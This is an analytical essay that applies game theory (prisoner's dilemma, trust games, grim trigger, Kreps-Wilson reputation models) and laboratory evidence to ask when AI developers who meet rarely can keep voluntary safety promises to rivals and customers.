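# Reputation as a basis for cooperation among AI developers who interact rarely

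## Why a safety promise between rivals is hard to keep

Companies that develop advanced AI have made safety promises, such as testing new models for certain dangers and holding back any model that fails. Many of these promises are voluntary, and a company that breaks one may face no court case or fine, though it can still lose its reputation. Since the 1980s, economists have worked out in some detail when that loss is large enough to make a party keep its word. It is most likely to be enough when the parties deal with each other often and can see what the others did. AI developers meet neither condition well. They come together to make or test promises only a few times a year, they see little of each other's internal work, and some of the most important decisions may never recur.

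### Two developers and one promise

Take two developers, A and B, each of which has promised not to release a model above an agreed level of risk. Each now has a model that tests above that level, and bringing it down would take months. Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* describes the worry with real names: if OpenAI gave its next model six more months of safety testing while Anthropic or Google went on at full speed, OpenAI could lose its lead. In arbitrary units, with A's payoff first in each cell, let the stakes be these:

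| | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 60, 60 | −100, 150 |
| **A breaks it** | 150, −100 | 10, 10 |

If B keeps its promise, A gets 60 by keeping its own and 150 by breaking it. If B breaks its promise, A gets −100 by keeping its own and 10 by breaking it. So A does better by breaking its promise, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both break their promises and get 10, when they could have had 60 each by keeping them. Game theorists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma, with keeping the promise called "cooperating" and breaking it "defecting". Here, an encounter is one occasion on which a player can keep or break a promise that others rely on, and the stage game is the game at a single encounter, taken alone.

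Mutual defection is an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can gain by changing its conduct alone. A developer that switched to keeping its promise while the other still defected would reduce its payoff from 10 to −100. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a developer that broke its promise alone would raise its payoff from 60 to 150.

OpenAI's post *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) defines cooperation as taking appropriate safety precautions. Companies that do so can still compete in everything else. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), the research paper behind the post, treats cooperation as a choice between two options but acknowledges that this is a simplification. Companies can invest more or less in safety, they can fall short without meaning to, and an agreement may be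 too vague to tell whether a company has broken it.

Under these payoffs, trust alone cannot give A a reason to keep its promise, and Askell and colleagues give a way to check this. If p is the probability A assigns to B keeping its promise, then keeping is worth 60p − 100(1 − p) to A, and breaking is worth 150p + 10(1 − p). Breaking is worth more by 110 − 20p, which is 110 when A is sure that B will defect and still 90 when A is sure that B will cooperate. The payoffs would have to change before trust could affect A's choice. If breaking its promise while B kept its own were worth only 40 to A, A would keep its promise whenever it put the chance of B doing so above about 85%, and trust would then matter a great deal.

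Many people inside AI companies describe something close to a prisoner's dilemma. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in November 2026 that his company would delay work on a new model by at least six weeks. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he called that a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His willingness to delay anyway suggests that companies do lose ground by holding back, but that this does not always stop them.

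The table also omits the risk that a disaster caused by one company's model could ruin the other company too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximising firms that choose how fast to develop while a safety threshold advances at its own steady rate. Once the leading firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The only equilibrium is for both to race when that risk is low and for both to hold back when it is high. In between, either can happen.

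The table gives a rough version of the same result. Let L be the expected loss to a developer from the added risk of disaster that its own breach creates. Breaking the promise gains a developer 90 against a rival that keeps it and 110 against a rival that breaks it. If L is below 90, both still break the promise. If L is above 110, both keep it out of self-interest. If L is between 90 and 110, each does whatever it expects the other to do. L excludes the harm to everyone else, so a risk can be intolerable to the public and still too small to restrain the companies.

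Nobody knows where L lies for a real model. The prisoner's dilemma is still the useful case to study because it is harder. Askell and colleagues note that any change of payoffs or beliefs that solves it would also solve the milder game in which each side wants to cooperate if the other does.

### Repetition, and the trouble with a last encounter

Developers A and B will probably meet again, and if they expect to, each has something to lose by cheating today. Whether this deters cheating depends on how their relationship ends.

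Suppose both developers know that there will be exactly four encounters. No encounter follows the fourth, so it is a single play of the stage game and both defect. At the third, both know they will defect at the fourth whatever they do now, so cooperating earns no later reward and defecting brings no extra punishment. They therefore defect at the third as well, and the same reasoning applies to the second and the first. Each developer gets a total payoff of 40, compared with 240 if both had cooperated throughout. This reasoning from the last encounter back to the first is called backward induction, and it gives the same result for a hundred encounters if both know which one is the last.

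In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) state that players in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed, finite number of times never cooperate in equilibrium. They add that anecdotes and experiments both suggest a good deal of cooperation in long games that do end, so the argument evidently misses something about how people play. It assumes that both players know when the game will end and are certain of each other's motives. Cooperation becomes possible again if either assumption is relaxed.

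If no encounter is known to be the last, each player has to weigh future payoffs against present ones. The discount factor is the present value of one unit of payoff at the next encounter, after allowing for delay and for the chance that no next encounter comes. If delay alone reduces a unit to 0.95 and there is a 10% chance that the two developers never meet again, the discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. A payoff of 60 at the next encounter is then worth about 51 today, and the same payoff one encounter later is worth about 44. When the factor is high enough, fear of losing those future payoffs can outweigh the 90 that a developer gains by cheating now.

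### Promises to people who are not rivals

Some safety promises are made to parties that are not competitors. A hospital that builds a service on a company's model relies on the company's word, and so does a government that holds off regulating because the company has said it will restrain itself. Neither is tempted to cheat in return. This situation is modelled by the trust game, in which one player decides whether to rely on another, who can then honour or abuse that reliance.

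Suppose a customer must decide whether to rely on a developer's safety promise. If the customer does not rely on it, each gets a payoff of 10. If the customer relies on it and the developer keeps it, each gets 60. If the customer relies on it and the developer breaks it, the developer gets 150 and the customer loses 100. If they interact only once, the developer would break the promise to get the 150. The customer can foresee this, so it does not rely on the promise. Relying on it would be worthwhile only if the customer thought the developer had at least about a 69% chance of keeping it.

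Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, use a closely related game in which a firm chooses high or low effort and a customer chooses a customised or standard product. Low effort always pays the firm more at the moment of choice, so if the game is played only once, the customer chooses the standard product, even though both would prefer high effort and the customised product.

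In the trust game, only the developer needs a reputation, and it doesn't have to meet the same customer twice. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, points out that a succession of one-time buyers can discipline a seller as well as a permanent buyer can, as long as each newcomer can observe the seller's history. Observing that history may be a burden, though. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models repeated dealings between AI users and developers, deducts from the user's payoff for every check on whether the developer has behaved safely.

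### Two things economists mean by reputation

Cabral distinguishes between expecting a party to *do* something and believing it to *be* something, two ideas that go under one name.

Reputation in the sense of expected conduct is a record on which others act. In an open-ended prisoner's dilemma, A and B might both keep their promises until either breaks one, and then defect forever. If both are patient enough, this is an equilibrium. Neither has hidden motives for the other to learn about. Mailath and Samuelson stress that, on this theory, a firm with a long clean record is no more likely to behave well tomorrow than it was on its first day. The record matters only because everyone treats it as though it does, and there is always another equilibrium in which they ignore it and defect throughout.

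People seem to respond to a rival's record in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. After the fifth round, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. An opponent's unsafe choice in the previous round was the most robust predictor of an unsafe choice. This finding deserves some caution because it comes from exploratory analysis after the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed.

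Reputation in the sense of what a party *is* depends on others being unsure of its motives. A player's type is its true motives, which only that player knows. Developer A might be a normal type, with exactly the payoffs in the table, or a commitment type, which keeps its promises even when it would gain by breaking them. Both types would publish the same pledge. A's reputation is the probability that others assign to its being the commitment type. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei 2020) instead assumes that every type of seller gains something from betraying its buyers, who do not know how much. This assumption may be more realistic for companies.

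Observers revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which weighs each explanation of an event by how likely it made the event. Suppose a customer gives A a 20% chance of being the commitment type and thinks a normal type would keep a promise half the time when it could gain by breaking it. If A keeps such a promise, the probability that it is the commitment type rises to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one in three, because a commitment type would have kept it for certain. After a second kept promise, the probability reaches one half. The customer now sees a 75% chance that A will keep its next promise, up from 60% at the start and above the 69% needed to rely on A. A single breach would reduce the probability that A is the commitment type to zero. If A had nothing to gain by breaking the promise, a normal type would also have kept it for certain, and the customer's estimate would have stayed at 20%.

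When players have hidden types, an equilibrium has to specify beliefs as well as actions. In a sequential equilibrium, every player acts optimally at every point in the game, and beliefs are derived from the strategies using Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

When players know which encounter will be their last, record-based reputation fails by backward induction. Belief-based reputation can survive, because a normal type may keep its promises for a time to pass for a commitment type, an idea that David Kreps and Robert Wilson modeled in 1982. But the belief-based theory's predictions are somewhat loose, because, as Fudenberg and Maskin show, a theorist can obtain any outcome possible in an endlessly repeated game by varying the unusual type that players have in mind, even while keeping its probability tiny.

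### What "infrequent" can mean

Rare interaction can mean that the parties face a decision only once, that they cannot see or identify each other, or that long gaps separate their meetings. Each of these harms cooperation in a different way.

The most likely example of a one-time decision is handing AI research over to AI systems. *Pacing the Frontier* reports that the leading companies believe they could be close to this, and warns that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. A developer that broke its word at that point might pull so far ahead that no rival could punish it. Askell and colleagues observed in 2019 that very rapid progress would make responsible development more like a one-shot game, but they also called the case for a definite finish line speculative and thought the race might go on indefinitely. Uncertainty about which encounter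 will be the last helps somewhat. If each encounter has a one-in-five chance of being the last, backward induction has no known endpoint to start from, but the discount factor cannot exceed 0.8.

Rivals also may not see what a developer is doing. Developers use models internally before they release them, and Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer lag between building a capability and deploying it makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a cheat can build up a larger lead before its rival reacts. The lag can also hide safety concerns. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released. Reputation also depends on a lasting identity. Cabral shows that a seller who can drop a damaged name and return under a new one at no cost has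 no reason to protect the old one. A company the size of OpenAI can hardly do that, though an anonymous publisher of downloadable models perhaps could.

Long gaps between meetings also make a promise harder to keep. Ya Libnan lists the dates on which the heads of the large AI companies publicly discussed restraint in the autumn of 2026. Amodei called for oversight on 12 September and others backed him, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, and their leaders spoke out again on 30 November. The parties were largely the same each time and knew each other well, but 17 days separated the first two occasions and about two months the next. A developer that broke its word just after one of them could benefit for weeks before the others next met to respond. A delayed response can still deter a patient developer, but patience doesn't help if nobody ever sees the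 breach.

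## How the time between encounters affects the incentive to keep a promise

How patient a developer must be to keep a promise depends on what it gains from breaking it, what it loses afterwards, and how soon the loss begins. We can use the payoffs of 150, 60, 10 and −100 to put numbers on each. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured what a broken safety promise is worth to an AI company.

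### The condition for keeping a promise

Suppose again that A and B keep their promises until either breaks one and then defect forever, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. Let d be the discount factor. If A always keeps its promise, it gets 60 now, 60d at the next encounter, 60d² at the one after, and so on, which adds up to 60/(1 − d). If A breaks its promise today, it gets 150 now and 10 at every later encounter, or 150 + 10d/(1 − d) in total. Keeping the promise is at least as good when

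60/(1 − d) ≥ 150 + 10d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 60 ≥ 150 − 140d, so

d ≥ (150 − 60)/(150 − 10) = 90/140, or about 0.64.

The same condition can be written as 90 ≤ 50d/(1 − d). The left side is what A gains today by cheating, and the right side is the present value of losing 50 (60 minus 10) at every later encounter. The earlier discount factor of 0.86 easily satisfies this condition. So does 0.8, the highest possible discount factor when each encounter has a one-in-five chance of being the last.

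Passing the test makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin show that the folk theorem always holds for two players. The theorem states that sufficiently patient players can get, in equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that leave each better off than the worst the other could force on it. These include the payoffs from full cooperation and from many worse outcomes.

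Permanent defection is also a harsh punishment, and B loses the same 50 at every encounter, so it might well prefer to forgive. If A expects B to forgive it after one encounter of punishment, A will cheat, because a single loss of 50 cannot offset a gain of 90. Two encounters of punishment deter A only if d is at least about 0.93.

### From patience to months

The discount factor is easier to judge in calendar time, where d = exp(−(r + h)D). Here r is the yearly rate at which the developer discounts later payoffs, h is the yearly rate at which the relationship may end, and D is the gap between encounters in years. If r = 0.1 and h = 0.2, the relationship has about an 18% chance of ending within a year, and d stays above 0.64 as long as D is below 0.442/0.3, or about 1.5 years.

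That is a long gap in AI, and the large developers meet more often. But the result is sensitive to h. A developer that estimates h at 1, meaning a 63% chance that the relationship ends within the year, can be trusted only if the gap between encounters is under about five months.

The calculation also assumes that B always notices a breach before the next encounter. Suppose instead that B notices with probability q, and that if B misses the breach it never finds out. (This requires B not to work it out from its own bad result, which it might blame on the market.) A now risks its future cooperation only with probability q, so the condition becomes

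90 ≤ 50qd/(1 − d), or d ≥ 90/(90 + 50q).

The condition is the same whether A plans to cheat once or to keep cheating until B catches it. If B notices half of all breaches (q = 0.5), d must be at least 0.78, and the longest workable gap between encounters falls to about 0.8 years. If B notices only a quarter (q = 0.25), d must be at least 0.88, and the longest workable gap is about 0.4 years. A one-in-five chance that an encounter is the last would now matter, because it leaves d just high enough at q = 0.5 but too low at q = 0.25.

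Late discovery also weakens the incentive to keep a promise. If B is certain to discover the breach, but only after one further encounter, A can cheat twice before it suffers. The condition becomes d² ≥ 0.64, which has the same effect as doubling the time between encounters. The two developers would have to meet at least about every nine months, instead of every year and a half.

### A much larger prize

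Some breaches might bring a decisive advantage, such as a lead in automated AI research that rivals cannot close. Suppose the gain from breaking the promise is 900 instead of 90, while the loss at each later encounter stays at 50. The table gives the lowest discount factor that deters a breach, and the longest gap between encounters that allows that discount factor when r + h = 0.3.

| Chance that B notices | Gain of 90 | Gain of 900 |
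|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.64; 1.5 years | 0.95; 66 days |
| 50% | 0.78; 0.8 years | 0.97; 33 days |
| 25% | 0.88; 0.4 years | 0.99; 17 days |

Even the right-hand column is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that each encounter is worth the same however often the developers meet. Meeting twice as often may only divide the same business into smaller pieces. This makes no difference for an ordinary breach, because the gain and the loss shrink together, but a one-off prize doesn't shrink. Suppose cooperation is worth 50 a year to A however often A and B meet. If it ends forever, A loses at most 50/0.3, or about 167, which is less than the one-off prize of 900.

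If the prize also puts A beyond punishment, A's reputation with that rival gives it no reason to keep its word, even if the two meet every day. The promise would have to depend on something else, such as making a breach physically difficult or detecting preparations for it while the rival can still respond.

### Why slower reports can help

For ordinary breaches, meeting more often should strengthen the incentive to keep a promise. *Continuous Cooperation*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that it is hard to make people care more about the future and often much easier to make them interact more frequently.

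Shortening the time between encounters can make cooperation harder when players see each other's conduct only through noisy signals. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) distinguishes three changes that a single discount factor combines: a lower interest rate, a shorter period for which players must stick to an action, and a shorter wait for information. All three have the same effect if players see each other's actions perfectly. If they see only noisy signals, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but either of the other two changes makes it harder when the interest rate is already low.

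Suppose that only A's conduct is in doubt, and that an inspector reports on it after each encounter. The report is bad 50% of the time if A broke its promise, and 10% of the time if A kept it. A breach therefore raises the chance of a bad report by 40 percentage points. If A gains 90 from a breach, the punishment for a bad report must reduce A's payoff by 90/0.4, or 225, to deter it. But A is also punished 10% of the time when it keeps its promise, so it loses an average of 22.5 per encounter, nearly half of the 50 that cooperation was worth.

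Now let the inspector hold the reports back and release them in pairs, with B punishing A only if both are bad. One breach raises the chance of two bad reports from 1% to 5%, so the punishment must cost 90/0.04, or 2,250. An honest A suffers it only 1% of the time. The average cost is again 22.5, but it now covers two encounters instead of one, so false alarms waste half as much. (Breaking both promises would gain A 180 and add 540 to its expected punishment, so that doesn't pay either.)

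The delay is essential. If A could see a good first report before the second encounter, A would know that B could no longer find two bad reports, so A could cheat safely.

But B must be able to impose a punishment of 2,250. With r + h = 0.3, and ignoring the slight discounting within each pair of encounters, permanently losing cooperation is a large enough punishment only if the developers meet at least about every three weeks. With a report after each encounter, gaps of up to about four and a half months would be short enough. So in this example, holding back reports helps partners who already meet very often, but would remove the deterrent for developers who meet a few times a year.

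Some experimental evidence suggests that an intermediate pace of interaction can support cooperation best, at least when people can communicate. In *Frequency of interaction*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019) had pairs of subjects play firms that repeatedly chose how much to produce and earned more if both limited production. Without communication, collusion was uncommon however quickly firms could adjust their output. When subjects could communicate at the start, they colluded more at every speed, and most often at an intermediate one.

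### Experiments on the chance of meeting again

The condition for keeping a promise is easy to test in a laboratory, because an experimenter can set the chance of another round. Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles play prisoner's dilemmas for money in anonymous pairs. No two students played together in more than one game. In some sessions, the roll of a four-sided die after each round determined whether the game continued, with a chance of zero, one half or three quarters. In others, students knew that the game would last exactly one, two or four rounds, which matched the average lengths of the games with dice.

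Once students had some experience, they cooperated about 9% of the time when there was no chance of another round, a little over 27% when the chance was one half, and a little over 37% when it was three quarters. The chance of another round mattered separately from the length of the game. In the first round, 46% cooperated if the game had a three-quarters chance of continuing, compared with 35% if it was certain to last four rounds. By the fourth round, the figures were 35% and 11%. The drop in the four-round game is roughly what one would expect from backward induction, though students did not carry the reasoning all the way back to the first round.

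Dal Bó also compared two games with different payoffs. In the first, mutual cooperation paid 65, cheating a cooperator paid 100, and mutual defection paid 35, so the formula puts the lowest workable discount factor at 35/65, or about 0.54. In the second, mutual cooperation paid 75 and mutual defection paid 45, which lowers the minimum to 25/55, or about 0.45. With a one-half chance of another round, the theory allows sustained mutual cooperation only in the second game. Both students in a pair cooperated in 3% of rounds in the first game and 19% in the second.

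That is good evidence that the threshold matters, but 19% is still low. One reason may be that players do not know what their partner will do. *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) describes a higher threshold that accounts for this uncertainty. If A thinks B is equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect from the start, A must also consider the possible loss of 100, and does better with grim trigger only if 50/(1 − d) is at least 250. That requires a discount factor of at least 0.80 instead of 0.64, which shortens the longest workable gap between encounters from a year and a half to about nine months.

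The higher threshold is about 0.67 for both of Dal Bó's games, so a three-quarters chance of continuing exceeded it but a one-half chance did not. Even at three quarters, both students cooperated in only 21% of rounds in one game and 26% in the other, so this kind of uncertainty cannot be the whole explanation.

Duffy and colleagues removed uncertainty about the other player's strategy by having subjects play against a computer that they knew would follow grim trigger. The payoffs made cooperation worthwhile whenever the chance of another round exceeded one half. Among university students in the main experiment, first-round cooperation rose from 10% when that chance was 0.1 to 76% when it was 0.7. Experimenters usually find a much weaker response between human players. This suggests that developers could gain a good deal by making clear in advance how they would respond to a breach.

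Few subjects followed the theory closely, and only 1% to 3% in each of the study's three groups made the best choice every time. Many cooperated at first and then defected in a round they guessed would be the last. Duffy and colleagues found that subjects did this more often as they gained experience. This was a mistake in the experiment, because the chance of an ending never changed, but a developer that sees a decisive moment approaching might be right to think that the chance of an ending is rising.

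### Experiments on the speed of response

In the airline industry, fast responses helped rivals cooperate at the public's expense. In the early 1990s, a computerised system let airlines change their prices rapidly and watch their competitors' prices. According to the US Department of Justice, this led to anticompetitive behaviour, which may have cost consumers up to $2 billion.

*A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012), which cites this case, measured the effect of speed in the laboratory. Pairs of students at the University of California, Santa Cruz played prisoner's dilemmas that lasted 60 seconds, then switched partners. In the continuous version, students could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and saw each other's choices almost at once. In another version, the 60 seconds were split into eight steps, and students saw each other's choices only at the end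 of each step. In the one-shot version, they saw them only at the end of the minute.

The researchers scaled the payoffs so that mutual cooperation was worth 10 and cooperating while the other player defected was worth 0. They varied the payoffs from cheating a cooperator and from mutual defection. The table shows the share of time the median pair spent in mutual cooperation from the 13th game onwards, once behaviour had settled.

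| Cheating a cooperator | Mutual defection | Continuous | Eight steps | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

Students in the continuous version typically responded to a defection within about 0.6 seconds, so defecting almost never earned them more than a cent. Offering to cooperate also carried little risk, because a student could withdraw the offer if the other student ignored it. Most pairs cooperated until the last few seconds.

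Backward induction predicts that the players would not cooperate at all, since everyone knew when the game would end. Friedman and Oprea explain why they did by comparing two mistakes. A player who waits too long to defect loses only what the other player can take before the first one reacts, while a player who defects much too early loses the benefits of cooperation for most of the remaining time. When reactions are fast, the first loss is tiny, and players who don't mind risking it will keep cooperating.

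From this they derived a formula for the share of time spent cooperating, and tested it in new sessions with between 2 and 60 steps. Cooperation never became established with two or four steps, and came close to the continuous level with sixty. Between those extremes, cooperation rates closely matched the formula. On the same scale, the payoffs of 150, 60, 10 and −100 become 15.6 for cheating a cooperator, 10 for mutual cooperation, 6.9 for mutual defection and 0 for being cheated. The formula then predicts cooperation about 88% of the time with sixty steps, 53% with fifteen, and little or none with eight. Two developers who met four times a year would need two years for eight encounters and fifteen years for sixty.

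Fast reactions may also change how a known ending affects people. In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) had 240 subjects, mostly University of Bologna students, play games in which they could switch actions about six times a second. Some games lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds, and others ended at random after an average of 20 or 60 seconds.

In the longer games, subjects cooperated about equally whether the ending was fixed (66% of the time on average) or random (67%). In the shorter games, they cooperated 63% of the time with a fixed ending and only 52% with a random one. Dal Bó found the reverse with slower, separate rounds. With experience, subjects facing a fixed ending also cooperated for longer, whereas in most experiments with separate rounds, subjects learn to defect sooner.

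Bigoni and colleagues warn against applying results from slow games to fast ones, and the reverse is surely risky too. AI developers may take weeks or months to discover a breach and respond to it, so Dal Bó's results and the eight-step games are probably a better guide than continuous play. The high rates of cooperation in continuous play show what developers could achieve if they could detect breaches and respond to them quickly.

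The Bologna researchers think that random endings hurt cooperation in short games because they made learning harder. When a game might stop after two seconds or last for a minute, a player cannot easily tell whether a good result came from cooperating or from luck. Their subjects had 23 games each in which to find out, whereas AI developers have to learn from the few encounters of a single game.

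## How doubt about a player's motives sustains cooperation in a game that ends

In laboratory experiments, students cooperate in games even when they know which round will be the last, although backward induction implies that they should defect from the start. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) found the same conflict in a story about a chain of shops and called it a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and game-theoretical reasoning. Attempts to resolve this conflict produced the belief-based theory of reputation, which explains how players can keep a promise for most of a game that they all know will end.

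### The chain-store paradox

A chain has a shop in each of several towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. In Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), the chain gets 0 if it shares, −1 if it fights, and more than 1 if the rival stays away. The rival gets 0 if it stays away. If it opens, it might get ½ when the chain shares and −½ when the chain fights.

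In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to scare off, so it shares the market, and the rival opens because it expects this. By backward induction, the same happens in every earlier town, even though common sense suggests that the chain should fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest. Milgrom and Roberts (1981), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, find it odd that even if the chain has fought every rival so far, the next one is still certain that it will share.

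Selten thought that explaining how people actually behave required a theory of limited rationality. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed that each player should assign its own probabilities to what the others will do later and then choose its best action. Under this approach, a chain would fight if it expected its rivals to predict its behaviour from its past. Kreps and Wilson objected that the theorist has to make up the rivals' behaviour instead of deriving it.

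### A small doubt

Kreps and Wilson kept the players fully rational but had the rivals assign a small probability to the chain enjoying price wars. An ordinary chain loses by fighting, but it can now gain by passing for one that enjoys it. If it ever shares a market, it reveals that it is ordinary, and every later rival opens a shop. Early in the game, that would cost it far more than one price war.

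With the payoffs above, rivals who see even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain enjoys fighting stay away as long as more than ten towns remain. They know that even an ordinary chain would fight in the early towns, so no price wars happen there.

Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result with a different model. Their chains vary continuously in how much a price war costs them, so no player has to choose at random, and the rivals suspect that the chain might follow a rule of always fighting. Suppose that every rival's alternative to opening is worth at least three quarters of what it would earn by sharing the market, on a scale where a price war gives it nothing. If the chain always fights, at most four rivals ever open when the suspicion is one in a thousand, nine when it is one in a million, and fourteen when it is one in a billion, however many towns there are.

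Milgrom and Roberts give several reasons why someone might hold such a suspicion about a company. The company may be playing a larger game that outsiders cannot see, or it may have found a way to bind itself in advance. It also consists of many people with their own preferences, so its decisions need not maximise any single objective. This last reason seems to apply well to AI developers, where more than a thousand employees have publicly asked for restraint. An outsider could reasonably think, without being at all sure, that such a company might keep a safety promise at a loss.

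### A promise with a deadline

The same reasoning applies to a developer that wants customers to trust it. In this version of the trust game, the number of encounters is again known, and each encounter is with a new customer who can see the developer's whole record. The developer still gets 150 for a breach, 60 for a kept promise and 10 if the customer stays out. But a kept promise is now worth 40 to the customer instead of 60, perhaps because the customer pays 20 for the service.

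If the customer thinks the developer will keep its promise with probability x, trusting is worth 40x − 100(1 − x) on average. Staying out is worth 10, so trusting is at least as good when x is at least b = 110/140, or about 0.79.

Let p be the probability customers assign to the developer being the commitment type, and let n be the number of encounters left, including the present one. The solution below adapts Kreps and Wilson's method, which starts from the last encounter and works backwards.

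With one encounter left, a normal developer breaks its promise, because breaking it yields 150, keeping it yields 60, and there are no later encounters to consider. Only a commitment type would keep the promise, so the customer trusts the developer only if p is at least b.

When two encounters are left and p is already above b, the last customer will trust a developer with a clean record. A normal developer that keeps its promise now gets 60, and then 150 by breaking the last one. If it breaks its promise now, it gets 150 and then 10. With a discount factor of d, keeping the promise is at least as good when 60 + 150d is at least 150 + 10d, which means d is at least about 0.64, so a reasonably patient developer keeps its promise.

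If p is below b, a normal developer cannot always keep this promise or always break it in equilibrium. If it always kept the promise, customers would learn nothing from seeing it kept, so the last customer would refuse to trust the developer, which would have given up 90 for no benefit. If it always broke the promise, a kept promise would prove that the developer was the commitment type. The last customer would then certainly trust it, so a normal developer would do better by keeping the promise.

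The normal developer must therefore keep the promise some of the time. Let s be the probability that it does. By Bayes' rule, a kept promise raises the customers' belief to p/(p + (1 − p)s). In equilibrium, this has to equal exactly b, which leaves the last customer indifferent between trusting and staying out. Solving for s gives

s = p(1 − b)/((1 − p)b).

Across both types, the chance that the developer keeps its promise is p + (1 − p)s, which simplifies to p/b. The customer at this encounter needs that chance to be at least b, so it trusts the developer only if p is at least b².

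The last customer must also choose at random, with odds that make the normal developer willing to do the same. If that customer trusts with probability t, the developer gives up 90 now by keeping the promise and gains 140t at the next encounter. These balance when 90 = 140td, so t = 0.64/d.

**Any number left.** Each step further back multiplies the belief that customers need by another b. With n encounters left, a customer trusts the developer if p is above bⁿ, refuses if p is below it, and is indifferent if the two are equal. A normal developer is certain to keep its promise if p is above bⁿ⁻¹. If p is lower, it keeps the promise with probability

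s = p(1 − bⁿ⁻¹)/((1 − p)bⁿ⁻¹),

and a kept promise then raises the belief to bⁿ⁻¹, exactly what the next customer needs in order to be indifferent.

Suppose there are twelve encounters, customers start with a belief of 0.33, and the discount factor is 0.95. The table shows what happens at each encounter if the developer has kept every promise so far and no customer has refused to trust it.

| Encounters left | Belief that the developer is the commitment type | Chance that the customer trusts it | Chance that a normal developer keeps its promise |
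|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 6 | 0.33 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 100% | 80% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 68% | 65% |
| 3 | 0.49 | 68% | 58% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 68% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.79 | 68% | 0% |

The game has three phases. In the first, which lasts seven encounters, customers trust the developer and it keeps its promises whatever its type. Customers learn nothing about its type from this clean record, because a normal developer would have the same one. They trust it because they can see that it still has too much to lose by breaking a promise.

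The second phase begins with five encounters left. From then on, a normal developer breaks its promise some of the time, so each kept promise now raises customers' belief that the developer is committed. But customers still become less willing to trust the developer, because the risk that a normal one will break its promise is growing just as fast.

In the third phase, trust collapses in one of two ways. The developer may break a promise, which proves that it is normal, or a customer may refuse to trust it. A refusal gives the developer no chance to prove itself, so the belief stays where it was. The next customer needs a higher belief to trust the developer, because one fewer encounter remains, so it refuses too, as does every customer after it. The chain store, by contrast, can win its reputation back by fighting a rival that opens a shop.

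Even a commitment type suffers from this. In the example, it has only a 21% chance of keeping customers' trust through to the last encounter, compared with about 3% for a normal developer.

Executives presumably do not decide at random whether to breach. Milgrom and Roberts's model suggests a more natural reading, in which developers differ in how much they would gain from a breach, and those with the most to gain breach first. The behaviour looks random to customers because they cannot tell the developers apart.

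### How many encounters a reputation needs

If the customers' belief is below bⁿ at the first encounter, they refuse to trust the developer, learn nothing, and keep refusing. Trust can begin only if the game is long enough that bⁿ is no higher than their belief. The first five powers of b are 0.79, 0.62, 0.49, 0.38 and 0.30, so with a belief of 0.33, trust requires at least five encounters. The ninth and tenth powers are 0.114 and 0.090, so with a belief of 0.10, it requires at least ten.

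These are the minimum numbers of encounters for a first customer to trust the developer. A normal developer is certain to keep even its first promise only if the game has at least one encounter more than the minimum. In the twelve-encounter game, customers with a belief of 0.33 can rely on the developer completely for the first seven encounters, and those with a belief of 0.10 for only the first two.

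Smaller beliefs require longer games, but the required length grows slowly. A belief of one in a hundred requires 20 encounters and a belief of one in a thousand requires 29, so each tenfold drop adds nine or ten. *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988), whose experiments the next section describes, estimated that subjects began with a belief of about 17%, which would require eight encounters here.

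The numbers also depend on how much customers stand to gain or lose. If a kept promise were worth 60 to them, as in the original trust game, b would be 0.69, and a belief of 0.33 would require only three encounters and a belief of 0.10 only seven. If customers stood to lose much more than 100, b would move towards one and the number of encounters would rise steeply.

The number of encounters is a serious constraint for developers whose promises are tested only a few times a year. Suppose everyone expects the current arrangements to end in two years and a developer's promise is tested once a quarter, for a total of eight encounters. Customers with a belief of 0.33 can rely on the developer for the first three, and customers with a belief of 0.10 never start to trust it. If the promise were tested monthly, there would be 24 encounters, and even the more doubtful customers could rely on the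 developer for the first 14 months.

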